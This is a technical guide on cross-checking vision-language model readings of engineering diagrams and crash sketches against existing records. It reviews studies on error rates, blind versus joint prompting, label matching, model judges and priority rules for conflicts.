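A report needed at least 1.0 point to pass. Of the 5,000 reports, 1,027 (20.5%) failed, with a 95% confidence interval of 19.4% to 21.6%. The failure rate ranged from 17.7% for fatal crashes to 22.8% for crashes with possible injuries. The diagrams and narratives helped identify which reports needed correction, but the corrected locations came from looking up the reference points in road data. The reference points were intersections for 931 of these locations, mileposts for 94 and street addresses for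 2.

The researchers chose the weights by judgment, and with these weights the county check never changes the result. Any two of the three larger checks are enough to pass, since even 0.5 + 0.5 reaches 1.0, but one of them plus the county check gives at most 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. A report could therefore pass with coordinates in the wrong county.

The diagram check compares the diagram with the narrative but not with the coordinates, so it misses cases where both name the right roads but the coordinates give a different location. A report with no diagram scores zero on this check, the same as one whose diagram contradicts the narrative.

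Skaug and Nojoumian had no verified locations to compare with, and they acknowledge that they tested only consistency. The study therefore doesn't measure how many of the 1,027 locations were wrong or how many corrections were right. The narrow confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. About 20% of reports failed the consistency test, which doesn't establish the paper's claim that about 20% of crash sites need correction.

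### Rules that repair piping diagrams

Rules can find errors even with only one source. Schulze Balhorn, Seijsener and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Autocorrection of Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs) on Graphs*, wrote 33 rules, each pairing a faulty pattern with a repair. A program searches the graph of a DEXPI file for these patterns. If it finds a pump with no check valve on its outlet, for example, it removes the connection after the pump, inserts the valve and reconnects the pipe.

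The researchers tested five of the rules on one demonstration sheet with 33 nodes. In 0.016 seconds, the program found every faulty pattern those rules describe, which the paper reports as 100% accuracy. But the program missed that the vessel and heat exchangers had no isolation valves, because no rule covered that.

In Schweidtmann's tests, the automatic checks in ChemE-as-Code caught all 19 faults that the researchers planted with the rules in mind, but only 4 of the 12 that a separate AI session planted without seeing the rules. They missed a relief valve set to open above the pressure its vessel was designed for. Passing such checks is therefore poor evidence that a record is correct.

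Automatic repair carries a further risk in a cross-check because the rules describe good engineering practice, which the drawing may not follow. If a program adds the missing check valve to the record but the drawing has none, the cross-check will count a correct reading as an omission and accept a reading that includes the valve only because pumps usually have one. It is safer to let the rules flag suspicious entries and leave the record unchanged until someone has looked at the drawing or the plant.

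### Estimating the error rate of each field

The direct way to find a record's error rate is to draw entries at random and establish the true values from better evidence. For an equipment list, that could mean inspecting the pumps. The checkers shouldn't see the recorded values until they have written down their own.

Suppose that engineers check 200 pumps from a list of 2,000, with these invented results:

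| Field | Pumps checked | Wrong entries | Error rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 200 | 2 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| What it feeds | 200 | 12 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Design pressure | 150 | 30 | 20% | 14.4% to 27.1% |

The error rate *p* is the number of wrong entries divided by *n*, the number checked. The range comes from Wilson's formula, which works well even when errors are rare:

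(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The error rate for the whole list is 8% (44 errors in 550 values). That is eight times the rate for pump type and less than half the rate for design pressure, so it would be a poor guide to which source to trust when the two sources conflict on either.

The design pressures need extra caution because the engineers couldn't read the nameplates on 50 pumps. If all 50 entries were right, the error rate in the sample would be 15%, and if all were wrong it would be 40%. The 95% range doesn't include this uncertainty.

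Checkers also make mistakes. In the Kentucky study's trial of 69 crashes, pairs of students agreed 82% to 93% of the time. With that much disagreement, a measured error rate of a few percent could come largely from the checkers, so two people should check each entry separately and return to the evidence where they differ. The students averaged 2.8 minutes per report. At that rate, one person would need about nine hours for 200 reports, and inspecting pumps would take longer.

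If an automatic test has already sorted the records, the sample can make use of it. Suppose that investigators established the true locations of 100 Ohio crashes that failed Skaug and Nojoumian's test and 100 that passed, and found 70 and 3 wrong locations. Since 20.5% of reports failed and 79.5% passed, the estimated error rate would be:

0.205 × 0.70 + 0.795 × 0.03 ≈ 0.167, or about 17%

A sample from the list can't reveal pumps the list omits. To find those, the engineers also need to pick areas of the plant at random and look up every pump they see there in the list. The share missing from the list indicates how often a real pump in the model's reading could look invented.

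## Getting a reading of the diagram that can be checked

Each entry in a record contains one fact, but a VLM asked to "describe this diagram" usually answers in prose. A sentence such as "the feed passes through a pair of pumps to the main vessel" combines several claims, omits the tags and matches no single entry. The prompt can ask for separate claims instead. Deciding whether the model should see the record while it reads the diagram is harder.

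### One claim at a time

A workable order is parts first, then the attributes of each part, then connections. Suppose a smudge covers the second arrowhead in the small plant drawing of T-100, P-101 and V-201. The reading might then include these lines, where the four numbers are the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box in pixels:

```
part        P-101  pump             [410, 300, 470, 360]
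attribute   P-101  pump type: not shown
connection  T-100 -> P-101          [220, 325, 410, 335]
connection  P-101 -- V-201          [470, 325, 690, 335]
            direction: not legible
```

"Not legible" means there is a mark the model can't make out, and "not shown" means the drawing doesn't give the information. A model without these options has to put something under pump type, and "centrifugal" is a likely guess. Offering the options doesn't guarantee the model will use them.

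Listing the parts first fixes the names used to describe the connections, but it also lets errors in the list affect them. A model that invents P-102 in the first step may then report pipes connected to it. If it overlooks a tank, the tank's pipes have no listed part to connect to, so the prompt should allow connections to unlisted parts.

The bounding boxes show a person where to look on the diagram. A model can invent coordinates too, but a person can easily reject a pump if its box contains only blank paper.

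### Whether smaller steps improve the reading

The largest gain comes from training a model to work in steps. In *Circuit-Think*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues trained a small open model to list a schematic's ports (its external terminals), then its devices, then the connections, with a box around each port and device. Its netlists had a 73.3% overlap score with the correct ones, against 39.1% for GPT-4o. The score was 35.4% without the steps and 49.9% without the boxes, so locations seem to help accuracy as well as checking. But the training rewards also changed in these comparisons, and asking an untrained model for boxes may help much less. The trained model's final netlists also overlapped only 85.8% with the connections it had just listed, so anyone running a cross-check should decide in advance whether to treat the listed connections or the final netlist as the model's reading.

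Another approach is to show the model less at a time. In *Chain-of-Region*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) used conventional image processing to divide scientific diagrams into regions, usually five. The VLM described each region in turn, and the final prompt included these descriptions and the coordinates of the shapes. On exam questions with 5,210 images, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 52.9%. Telling it only to summarise the image region by region raised accuracy to 46.9%, but the same instruction added one percentage point or less for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Using too many regions made the results worse. The researchers scored exam answers but didn't count invented details.

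Results for crash sketches are mixed. *CrashAgent*, a system by Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), reads sketches from the same US database as the crash study. It asks separately about roads, lanes, and the positions and movements of road users, starting with cut-outs that contain few elements and working up to the whole sketch. The paper says the system settles inconsistent answers by voting, but it describes a fixed order of priority in which the road step overrules the lane step, which overrules the position step. The described method does not take a majority vote over repeated readings.

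The researchers tested the sketch reader with three models on three types of artificial road layout. The share of layouts with the correct lane counts rose in six of the nine combinations of model and layout type and fell in the other three. On the hardest intersections, GPT-4o improved from 27% to 50%, while Claude 3.7, the model used in the crash study, fell from 47.5% to 40%. The highest share in any combination was 58.2%.

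### Reading connections or inferring them

*From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (Zhu, Duong and colleagues, 2026) splits the reading of piping diagrams into two stages. Gemini 3.0 Pro first saw the drawing in eight slices and listed only the equipment and instrument tags. Another instance of the model then worked out the connections from that list without seeing the drawing. The researchers compared this with a single prompt that asked for everything at once, and ran each version ten times on two diagrams. The table gives the average percentage of true tags and connections that each version found.

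| | Tags, simpler diagram | Connections, simpler diagram | Tags, complex diagram | Connections, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 86.3 | 55.6 | 78.4 | 58.9 |
| Two stages | 100 | 50.2 | 100 | 37.8 |
| Two stages, with a process overview and design rules | 100 | 80.6 | 99.7 | 74.1 |

Asking for tags alone clearly helped the model find them. The second stage then infers the connections from the tags and, in the best version, from rules about how engineers usually lay out plants. That may be good enough for a first digital copy of an old drawing, but it is a serious flaw in a cross-check, which is meant to test plausible connections based on normal practice. It is safer to use only the first stage and ask for the connections in a separate prompt that includes the image.

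These percentages also leave out anything the model added. A second measure in the paper counts every discrepancy, including extra items, and averages 24 for the simpler diagram in the best version. The model missed about 10 of that diagram's 53 true connections and none of its tags, so the other 14 or so discrepancies were mostly additions or connections of the wrong type.

### Labels that the model corrects

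A label is often the only thing that links a part in the drawing to its entry in the record. If the model misreads it, every claim about that part is matched to the wrong entry or to none. General-purpose VLMs are particularly prone to misreading labels by correcting the text.

Lee, Mohta and colleagues, in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered words in 1,706 documents and had seven systems transcribe the pages. In one version, they swapped letters for similar-looking ones, so that "standard" became "stsnbard". On academic papers altered in this way, the F1 score for words fell by 12.4 and 14.2 points for the two general-purpose VLMs, but by only 0.2 points for Tesseract, a conventional program that recognises text character by character. The researchers had altered only about one word in eight, so these drops suggest that the VLMs got most of the altered words wrong. When the larger of the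 two, Qwen3-VL-235B, misread an altered word, it wrote the original word 80% of the time.

In a cross-check, such a correction can hide a drafting error. If the drawing has "RECIEVER" and the record has "RECEIVER", the corrected reading matches the record and nobody notices the misspelling. A correction can also link a claim to the wrong item, for instance when a plant has both a "FLASH GAS" and a "FLUSH GAS" line.

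Tags such as P-108 are closer to random strings, which the models almost never turned back into the original word. The models could still misread these strings, though the larger model's score fell by only 1.9 points. Lee and colleagues didn't test prompts that include the record, but these may increase the risk, because a model could read a smudged P-108 as a P-103 listed in the record.

One precaution is to ask the VLM for the exact characters, including apparent mistakes, and to run an OCR program like Tesseract on the same labels. A mismatch is only a reason to check the drawing, because Tesseract did slightly worse than the larger VLM on unaltered pages. Both systems may also have more trouble with drawings than with ordinary pages, because drawings contain small and rotated text.

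### Blind or joint reading

In a *blind reading*, the model interprets the diagram before it receives the record. In a *joint reading*, it receives both together, as in the crash study. CrashAgent also uses joint reading, because it gives the VLM a text summary of data from the crash report. One of its sample outputs describes the road layout as confirmed by the crash summary.

Blind reading keeps the model's agreement with the record informative. Suppose a model misreads 10% of connections, 5% of the record's entries are wrong, and these errors are independent. Both sources are then right about 85.5% of connections and both wrong about 0.5%. Even if they always made the same mistake when both were wrong, at most 0.5 in 86, or about 0.6%, of the agreed connections would be wrong. If the model copies the record instead, the two agree on everything and 5% of the agreed connections are wrong,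 the same error rate as the record alone.

Joint reading also has an advantage, because context can settle what a symbol means. A circle containing an M might be a motor or a meter, and an equipment list may show which. *Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding the text of radiology reports to medical images cut the average number of hallucinated keywords from 1.14 to 0.25. Jiang and colleagues found that adding a netlist to a schematic raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at identifying connections from 67.1% to 78.1%. In both cases, though, the added text may contain the answer, so the gains don't show that the models got more information from the images.

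A test with chest X-rays suggests that vision-language models may use an image less when they also have text describing it. In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) asked a medical VLM 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 X-rays, then swapped each image for one from another study, usually of the same patient. The swap changed 20.9% of the answers when the model had only the image, but 4.3% when the prompt also included the report on the original X-ray. The two images often showed the same findings, so many answers should have stayed the same. But with the report in the prompt, answers changed no more often when the finding in question differed between the images than when it was the same. Warning the model that the report might be wrong made no clear difference.

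In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern inside a model. They blocked its access to the image while it wrote step-by-step answers to counting questions. Accuracy fell, but it hardly changed when the prompt already listed the colours the model needed.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of blind and joint reading. It pairs each of 499 computer-generated pictures of odd scenes with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect to see. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy under four arrangements. In the last two, a second call is given a written description of the image, but not the image, and reconciles the description with the sentence.

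| | Joint reading | Blind description alone | Description made with the text, then reconciled | Blind description, then reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 49.7 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7 | 54.9 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 39.7 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7 | 35.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8 | 48.3 | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3 | 32.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 |

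The last two columns differ only in whether the model saw the text while describing the image. Hiding the text raised GPT-5.1's score by 20.5 points and four other models' scores by 3.5 to 8.2 points, but lowered Kimi-K2.5's by about 5 points. Much of the improvement over joint reading therefore came from working in two steps, though Qwen3-Instruct did best with everything in one prompt.

Even a false sentence can help a model find the relevant part of a picture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.6% with the image and question alone and 52.3% in joint reading, although the joint prompt also told it to prioritize the image.

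These results may not carry over to diagrams and records, because the images showed scenes and the text was always wrong, whereas most entries in a good record are right. The wording of the text also mattered a lot. When GPT-4o wrote the false sentences for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1's joint score was 68%.

Asking the model to label each claim as coming from the image or the text is a weaker safeguard than hiding the text. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, gave 11 open models images with unrelated captions and asked what was in either the image or the caption. The best models were almost always right, but many smaller ones were unreliable. A diagram and its record describe the same thing, so identifying which one a claim came from should be harder.

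For a cross-check, the evidence favours having the model read the diagram without the record first, and saving that reading. The user can then show the model the record in a separate call and have it look again at anything it marked "not legible". The user should store the new answers separately, as readings made with the record's help. This keeps most of the benefit of context without losing the independent reading. Anyone who only has the model read the diagram and record together needs to test whether it copies from the record, for example by planting errors there.

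### Where to put the image in the prompt

Putting the image before the question usually gives better answers. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, tested three open models on 3,088 questions about diagrams. The models scored 84% to 88% with the image first and 65% to 79% with the question first. Zhang (2026), in *Where the Image Sits*, found a similar effect in models that pick an option without writing anything out. Moving the image to the end of the prompt lowered their accuracy by 18.6 points.

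According to *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026), a question placed before the image does direct the model towards relevant parts of the image, but the model makes little use of the question when answering because hundreds of image patches separate it from the answer. Repeating the question after the image recovered most of the lost performance. One of the five models tested, Gemma-3-27B, did about equally well with either order.

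Putting the diagram first doesn't prevent copying, however. In the X-ray study, swapping the image changed the answer about equally often whether the report came before or after the image. A joint prompt that starts with the diagram still produces a joint reading, because the model has both sources before it starts writing.

### What repeated readings can show

Running the same prompt several times exposes errors that the model makes only some of the time. If P-102 appears in two readings out of five, someone should check the drawing. Agreement between readings is less informative, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

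Suppose that a model makes a particular yes-or-no error with a fixed probability in each of five independent readings:

| Chance of the error in one reading | Chance that the five readings disagree | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% |
| 70% | 83% | 84% |
| 95% | 23% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

A majority vote across repeated readings removes most of the occasional errors but makes the frequent ones more likely to appear in the final reading. Settings that reduce randomness in a model's output make its readings agree more often without making them more accurate.

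Zhu and colleagues' ten runs show that poor results can be fairly stable. On the complex diagram, the two-stage version without design rules averaged 116.6 discrepancies per run, with a standard deviation of 8.2. They don't report whether the same connections were wrong each time, so a vote across runs might have fixed some of them.

Each repeat reading should start in a new conversation, because a model asked to "check again" still has its previous answer in context. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) found that multimodal reasoning models tend to rely more on what they have written than on the image.

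Using a different model for some of the readings helps when the models have different weaknesses, but it helps less with errors that come from shared background knowledge. For example, the open models in the UML test did much worse on arrows that contradicted common sense, so several of them could agree on the same wrong direction. An independent record would be more likely to expose that mistake than another reading.

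## Comparing the reading with the record

Once the claims and the record entries share a format, ordinary code can do most of the comparison. A program matches names that refer to the same part, then matches the connections, and sorts every item into one of four outcomes. It matches names first because a mistake there affects every later step.

### Matching names

Once the names are in a common format, tags such as P-101 should match exactly. Descriptive labels need a looser test. A common method counts the single-character changes that turn one label into the other and compares that number with the label's length. *An Online Reference-Free Evaluation Framework for Flowchart Image-to-Code Generation* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2026) treats flowchart labels as the same if they are at least 90% similar, which allows for a misread apostrophe. But "HEAT EXCHANGER 1" and "HEAT EXCHANGER 2" would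 also match, because they differ in only one of 16 characters and are 94% similar. If a claim fits two entries about equally well, a person should choose between them.

*Case Study* (2025) describes software for digitising gas plants. The software reads the codes on a piping diagram, looks each one up in the plant's equipment list and links it to the nearest symbol. It then uses the equipment type in the list to adjust its estimate of what the symbol is. That last step makes sense for digitising old drawings, but a cross-check should leave it out because it would change the reading to fit the record before anyone had compared the two.

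### Matching connections

After comparing the names, the program looks for connections that join the same two parts, and only then compares their directions. If it did both at once, a reversed arrow would appear as two connections, one found only in the reading and the other only in the record, instead of as a single pipe with conflicting directions.

Whether two connections count as the same depends on the kind of diagram. A circuit stays the same if the two ends of a resistor are swapped, but not if the pins of a transistor are. *NetlistBench* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on netlists, and its marking program applies such rules. The program ignores the order of the pins on resistors, capacitors and inductors, and treats 1k and 1000 as equal. It also requires identical net names, but a cross-check should ignore differences in net names.

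### What each outcome allows

| Outcome | Possible explanations | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Both are right, both contain the same error, or the model copied the record | Accept the claim if the reading was blind and the record is independent |
| Conflict | The reading is wrong, the record is wrong, or they describe different revisions | Keep both values and apply the priority rule |
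| Only in the reading | The model invented it, it lies in a silent field, or the record omits it | Look at that part of the drawing |
| Only in the record | The model overlooked it, or the drawing doesn't show it | Look at the drawing again, but don't add the item to the reading as if the model had seen it |

As with the standby pump in the earlier example, an item found only in the reading counts as a conflict if the record is complete for that kind of item.

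Answers such as "not legible" need to be treated separately because they contain nothing to check against the record. If the model reports a pipe between P-101 and V-201 but can't make out its direction, the pipe may match the record while its direction remains unchecked.

### Ten claims against nine entries

Suppose the small plant now also has a heat exchanger, E-301, and a relief valve, PSV-201. The new drawing may show pump types, spare pumps and control signals. The equipment list gives each item's tag and type, what it feeds, and the pumps' design pressures. It has no columns for pump type or control logic, and it may leave out spares.

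| Claim in the reading | Entry in the record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| T-100 is a tank | Same | Agreement |
| P-101 is a pump | Same | Agreement |
| V-201 is a vessel | Same | Agreement |
| E-301 is a heat exchanger | Same | Agreement |
| T-100 feeds P-101 | Same | Agreement |
| P-101 feeds V-201 | Same | Agreement |
| E-301 feeds V-201 | V-201 feeds E-301 | Conflict |
| P-102 is a standby pump | None | Only in the reading |
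| P-101 is centrifugal | None | Only in the reading |
| P-101 starts when the level in T-100 rises | None | Only in the reading |
| None | PSV-201 is a relief valve | Only in the record |
| None | P-101 has a design pressure of 6 bar | Only in the record |

Precision is the share of claims that agree with the record, and recall is the share of record entries that the reading reproduces. F1 combines the two:

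precision = 6/10 = 0.60

recall = 6/9 ≈ 0.67

F1 = (2 × 6)/(10 + 9) ≈ 0.63

These figures measure agreement with the list, which isn't the same as accuracy in reading the drawing. If the drawing shows the standby pump, the pump type and the control signal, nine of the ten claims are correct and precision is 0.90. If it also shows everything in the list, it contains 12 items, of which the model reported nine correctly, so recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.82. Until someone checks the three unmatched claims against the drawing, precision should be reported as a range from 0.60 to 0.90, assuming that the list is right about the conflict.

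Separate scores for parts and connections are more informative than one total. Here the model got four of its five parts right but only two of its three connections. The gap can be much wider on real schematics. *PCBnet* (2026) reports that general-purpose models identified about 30% of the components on circuit-board schematics and recovered fewer than 10% of the connections.

A single misread digit can also distort the scores. If the model had read P-101 as P-107 throughout, the pump and both of its pipes would no longer match, leaving three agreements instead of six. Precision would fall to 0.30 and recall to 0.33, although the model would have made only one more mistake.

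Zhu and colleagues count discrepancies, which gives a rough guide to how much work the corrections will take. If the count also included attributes and control logic, it would be six in the original example, or seven if the program failed to pair the two versions of the reversed pipe.

### Comparing whole graphs

A program can sometimes recognise a misread tag from its position. The reading has P-107 between T-100 and V-201, where the record has P-101. Exact graph matching applies this idea to the whole diagram. It ignores the names and checks whether the parts of one graph can be paired with those of the other so that every connection in either graph matches one in the other. If they can, the graphs are isomorphic.

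Comparing structure while ignoring names can miss swapped labels. *SINA* (Aldowaish, Karumanchi and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that turns images of circuits into netlists. Of 40 circuits tested, 37 netlists had the right structure, but only 36 behaved like the original in simulation. In the paper's example of this difference, the tool had swapped the labels of resistors R1 and R2, so the circuit produced a different output even though every wire was in the right place. Structure matching is therefore best used only on items that name matching leaves unmatched, and a person should check any pair it finds as a probable misread tag.

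Language models are a poor substitute for this kind of program. Ma, Wang and colleagues asked six models, with their reasoning modes off, whether two netlists described the same circuit under different names. Across 100 pairs, the models' accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. Turning on reasoning raised the weakest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to 97%. Newer models may do better, but standard graph software can give an exact answer, and the researchers used it to check their answer key.

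### Rule engines and the graphs they receive

A rule engine, a program that applies rules like those used to repair piping diagrams, can also test the reading. But an error in the graph can make the engine report a fault that isn't in the drawing.

*Sketch2Feedback* (Bansal, 2026) tested this approach on computer-generated imitations of student diagrams. Conventional image-processing software detected the wires and components, and a program linked nearby ones. A rule engine then checked the resulting graph for mistakes, and a small VLM put the findings into words. On 40 circuit diagrams, this system had a hallucination rate of 0.925, compared with 0.750 for LLaVA-1.5, an older VLM that worked directly from the image. Bansal traced the system's false reports to the image-processing step. The software detected things that weren't there, the rules treated them as faults, and the VLM accurately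 described those faults.

The rule-based system also found more of the real errors in the circuits, 24% compared with 2% for LLaVA-1.5. On physics sketches of the forces acting on an object, both systems had a hallucination rate of 0.375, but LLaVA-1.5 found more of the errors.

It is unclear what the 0.925 measures. Bansal defines it as the share of reported errors that were false, but the system's precision of 0.522 puts that share at 0.478. If it were the share of diagrams with a false report, 37 of the 40 diagrams would have one, but the published precision and recall fit 12 correct reports out of 23, which leaves only 11 false ones. The figure is a sign of frequent false alarms, but it can't be used as an error rate.

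Rule-based checking works better with a better graph. In *Beyond Pixels*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2026) built their graph from the computer-aided design files behind a power company's schematics. They asked six models to find faults such as a circuit grounded at two points. The models' average accuracy was 12% with only the image, about 28% when they received the graph but had to interpret it themselves, and 47% when a model chose which rule to apply and a program applied it to the graph. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from using a program to do the checking.

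Even the best arrangement was wrong more than half the time. Code ran the checks, but language models chose them and helped work out the connections from the lines in the file. The published averages cover only ten tasks per model.

### Asking a second model to look

Code can't check the three claims that appear only in the reading, because the record contains nothing about them. Someone has to compare them with the drawing, and a second VLM can do some of that work.

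Nguyen and colleagues use this approach to score a model's reading of a flowchart when no record exists. To estimate recall, they run text recognition on the image and count how many of the recognized labels appear in the reading. To estimate precision, they use visual entailment, which means judging whether an image supports a statement. They ask a different VLM whether each reported box and arrow is visible in the image, and count the yes answers.

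They tested the method on 197 flowcharts with known answers, using readings from four models. With the best checkers, the estimates correlated closely with the true scores, averaging 0.97 for recall, 0.91 for precision and 0.94 for F1. The estimated F1 was off by about one percentage point on average. The correlation for precision depended heavily on the checker. It was 0.91 with Gemini 2.5 Pro but about 0.35 with its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

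The method has a serious gap for diagrams, because text recognition finds only labels. If the reading leaves out an arrow, the estimated recall doesn't change.

High correlations also don't show how many individual invented items the checker catches. Nguyen and colleagues report a false-positive rate of about 2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judging by the F1 scores reported alongside it, this is roughly the share of accepted items that were false, rather than the share of false items that the checker accepted. Suppose a reading has 100 items, five of them invented, and the checker accepts all the real items and two of the invented ones. Only about 2% of the accepted items are false, but the checker has missed 40% of the invented items.

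Aldowaish and colleagues use a second model more cautiously. GPT-4o independently lists the components in a circuit, and a program compares their types and numbers with the main detector's results. Any difference goes to the user. This check would catch an extra pump but not a reversed pipe.

### How far to trust a model as judge

Kulkarni and Pudukotai Dinkarrao (2026), in *MultModLM*, report that model judges barely agree with people about schematics. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each drew schematics from 99 pieces of code describing digital hardware. Each model then judged the other's drawings against the code on eight yes-or-no criteria, and people rated the drawings too. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

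κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of verdicts on which two raters agree. *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT's kappa with the human ratings was 0.013, and Gemini's was 0.000.

These numbers may exaggerate the disagreement. Kappa is also zero whenever one rater gives the same verdict every time. GPT rejected about 69% of the items it judged. If the human raters had rejected every item, observed agreement and chance agreement would both have been about 69%, and kappa would have been zero. Kulkarni and Pudukotai Dinkarrao don't publish how often the human raters said yes, though in the one example they print, the human verdict was no on all eight criteria. In *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a model judge and a majority of human raters disagreed on only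 one of 130 answers, yet kappa was close to zero because nearly all the verdicts were the same.

The MultModLM result also concerns drawings that models made, so it is only indirect evidence about checking a reading of an existing diagram.

Model judges do better when they compare text with text. In *LED-BENCH* (2026), three judges marked answers to questions about engineering drawings using a written reference answer, without seeing the drawing. Their majority verdict matched the human one for 95.6% of 90 answers, with a kappa of 0.902. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office work, compared one judge's scores with human scores. The correlation was 0.79 for text and −0.26 for visual material, with only 24 items of each.

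These studies differ too much to prove that images are the cause. They do suggest using a model to determine whether "cooler" in the reading means the same as "heat exchanger" in the record, but using its assessment of the drawing itself only to choose what a person should check.

### The same model reviewing itself

The easiest checker to use is the model that produced the reading, but it tends to accept its own mistakes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own as when it came from another model. Hiding the original answer and asking the question again didn't solve the problem, because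 the models made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time.

Other evidence is more favourable. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 photographs, then asked it whether each object it had invented was in the image. Removing the objects it now said were absent cut the share of descriptions with an invented object from 49.0% to 36.0%. But the researchers asked only about invented objects, so the test doesn't show how many real ones the same questions would have removed. Telling whether a photograph contains a clock is also easier than making out a fine detail in a medical scan, and reading a small arrowhead in a diagram is probably more like reading the scan.

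Jin and colleagues had the model turn a disputed answer into a narrow question about something visible, then answer it without seeing either competing answer. In an early test, this overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. For the plant drawing, "How many pump symbols are in this box?" is a better question than "Is P-102 a standby pump?" For the disputed pipe, the model could say which end of the line has the arrowhead, without seeing the reading or the record.

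Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, look at another weakness of self-review. A model that sees the image and its own draft together may let the draft influence what it reports seeing, much as the record can influence a joint reading. Their system, TIGER, keeps the two apart. The model lists the facts it can see in the image before any draft exists. Later, in a separate step, it breaks its draft into claims without looking at the image. A program then gives each claim a risk score:

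risk = (1 − support) + λ × conflict

Support is high if the claim closely resembles an observed fact. Conflict is high if an observed fact on the same topic supports a different conclusion, and λ sets how much conflict counts. The model then rewrites only the riskiest claims.

In a test on photographs, 7.0% of the original descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't there. Ordinary self-review, using the image and draft together, raised this to 8.0%. Separating observations from claims brought it back to about 7%, and adding the risk scores reduced it to 5.0%. The rise to 8.0% is about the size of the normal variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that self-review increases these errors. The fall to 5.0% is more convincing, though the full procedure took about five times as long as writing a single description.

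Zhao and colleagues didn't test TIGER on diagrams. A cross-check could adapt it by using the record in place of the observed facts, with two changes. TIGER compares facts by similarity of meaning, which may not distinguish P-101 from P-107, so the cross-check would still need to match tags exactly. TIGER's risk score also puts contradicted and unmatched claims on one scale. A cross-check has to keep them separate, because the priority rule can settle a contradiction, but someone has to look at the drawing to settle an unmatched claim.

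## Deciding which source prevails in a conflict

In the ten-claim example, the reading had E-301 feeding V-201, while the equipment list had V-201 feeding E-301. A program can find that conflict but can't determine which value is right, so the user needs a *priority rule* chosen in advance. Someone who decides case by case may pick the more plausible answer, even though the cross-check is supposed to test plausible answers.

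The rule can put either the record or the diagram first, rank them differently for each field, weight them by reliability, or leave the conflict to a person. The best choice depends mostly on how often each source is wrong.

### Differences that need no priority rule

Some differences between the record and the reading aren't conflicts. Under the US General Services Administration's *Specifications and Drawings for Construction* (2019), two requirements in a construction contract are inconsistent only if a contractor can't comply with both. By the same test, "pump" in the record and "centrifugal pump" in the reading are compatible, because one machine can be both.

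Two conflicting sources can also each be correct for a different version, as with the rerouted pipe from P-101, where engineers had updated the equipment list but not the drawing. A priority rule would discard one value, and anyone who later used the conflicts to estimate error rates would wrongly count this one as an error.

The user should compare the two sources' dates and revision numbers before applying the rule. If they differ, it is best to find a revision of one source that matches the other. If none exists, the result should include both values with their dates.

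The newer source doesn't always describe the current plant. A list exported yesterday may contain old data, and a new drawing may show a change that nobody has built yet. Choosing by date is simpler for crash files. NHTSA's 2018 coding manual for its fatal crash database lets a police report correct an early notification, a supplemental police report correct the first police report, and a reconstruction report correct them all. This works because every report describes the same past event, and later reports can draw on more evidence.

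### When the record is more likely to be right

Take a field with two possible values, such as the direction of flow in a pipe. Let *a* be the share of fields that the reading gets wrong and *b* the share that the record gets wrong, and assume that the errors are independent. The sources conflict when exactly one of them is wrong, so the chance that the record is right in a conflict is:

*a*(1 − *b*) / (*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*))

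Here is what that means for 1,000 fields at two different pairs of error rates:

| | Reading wrong 20%, record wrong 2% | Reading wrong 5%, record wrong 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 784 | 760 |
| Only the reading wrong | 196 | 40 |
| Only the record wrong | 16 | 190 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Total conflicts | 212 | 230 |
| Conflicts in which the record is right | 92% | 17% |

The record is the better choice whenever *a* is larger than *b*, but always preferring it makes the result no more accurate than the record alone. In the first case, the record has 20 wrong values, and a record-first rule leaves all 20 in place. A person who settled the 212 conflicts correctly would leave only four. For fields that both sources cover, the main benefit of the comparison is therefore the list of conflicts.

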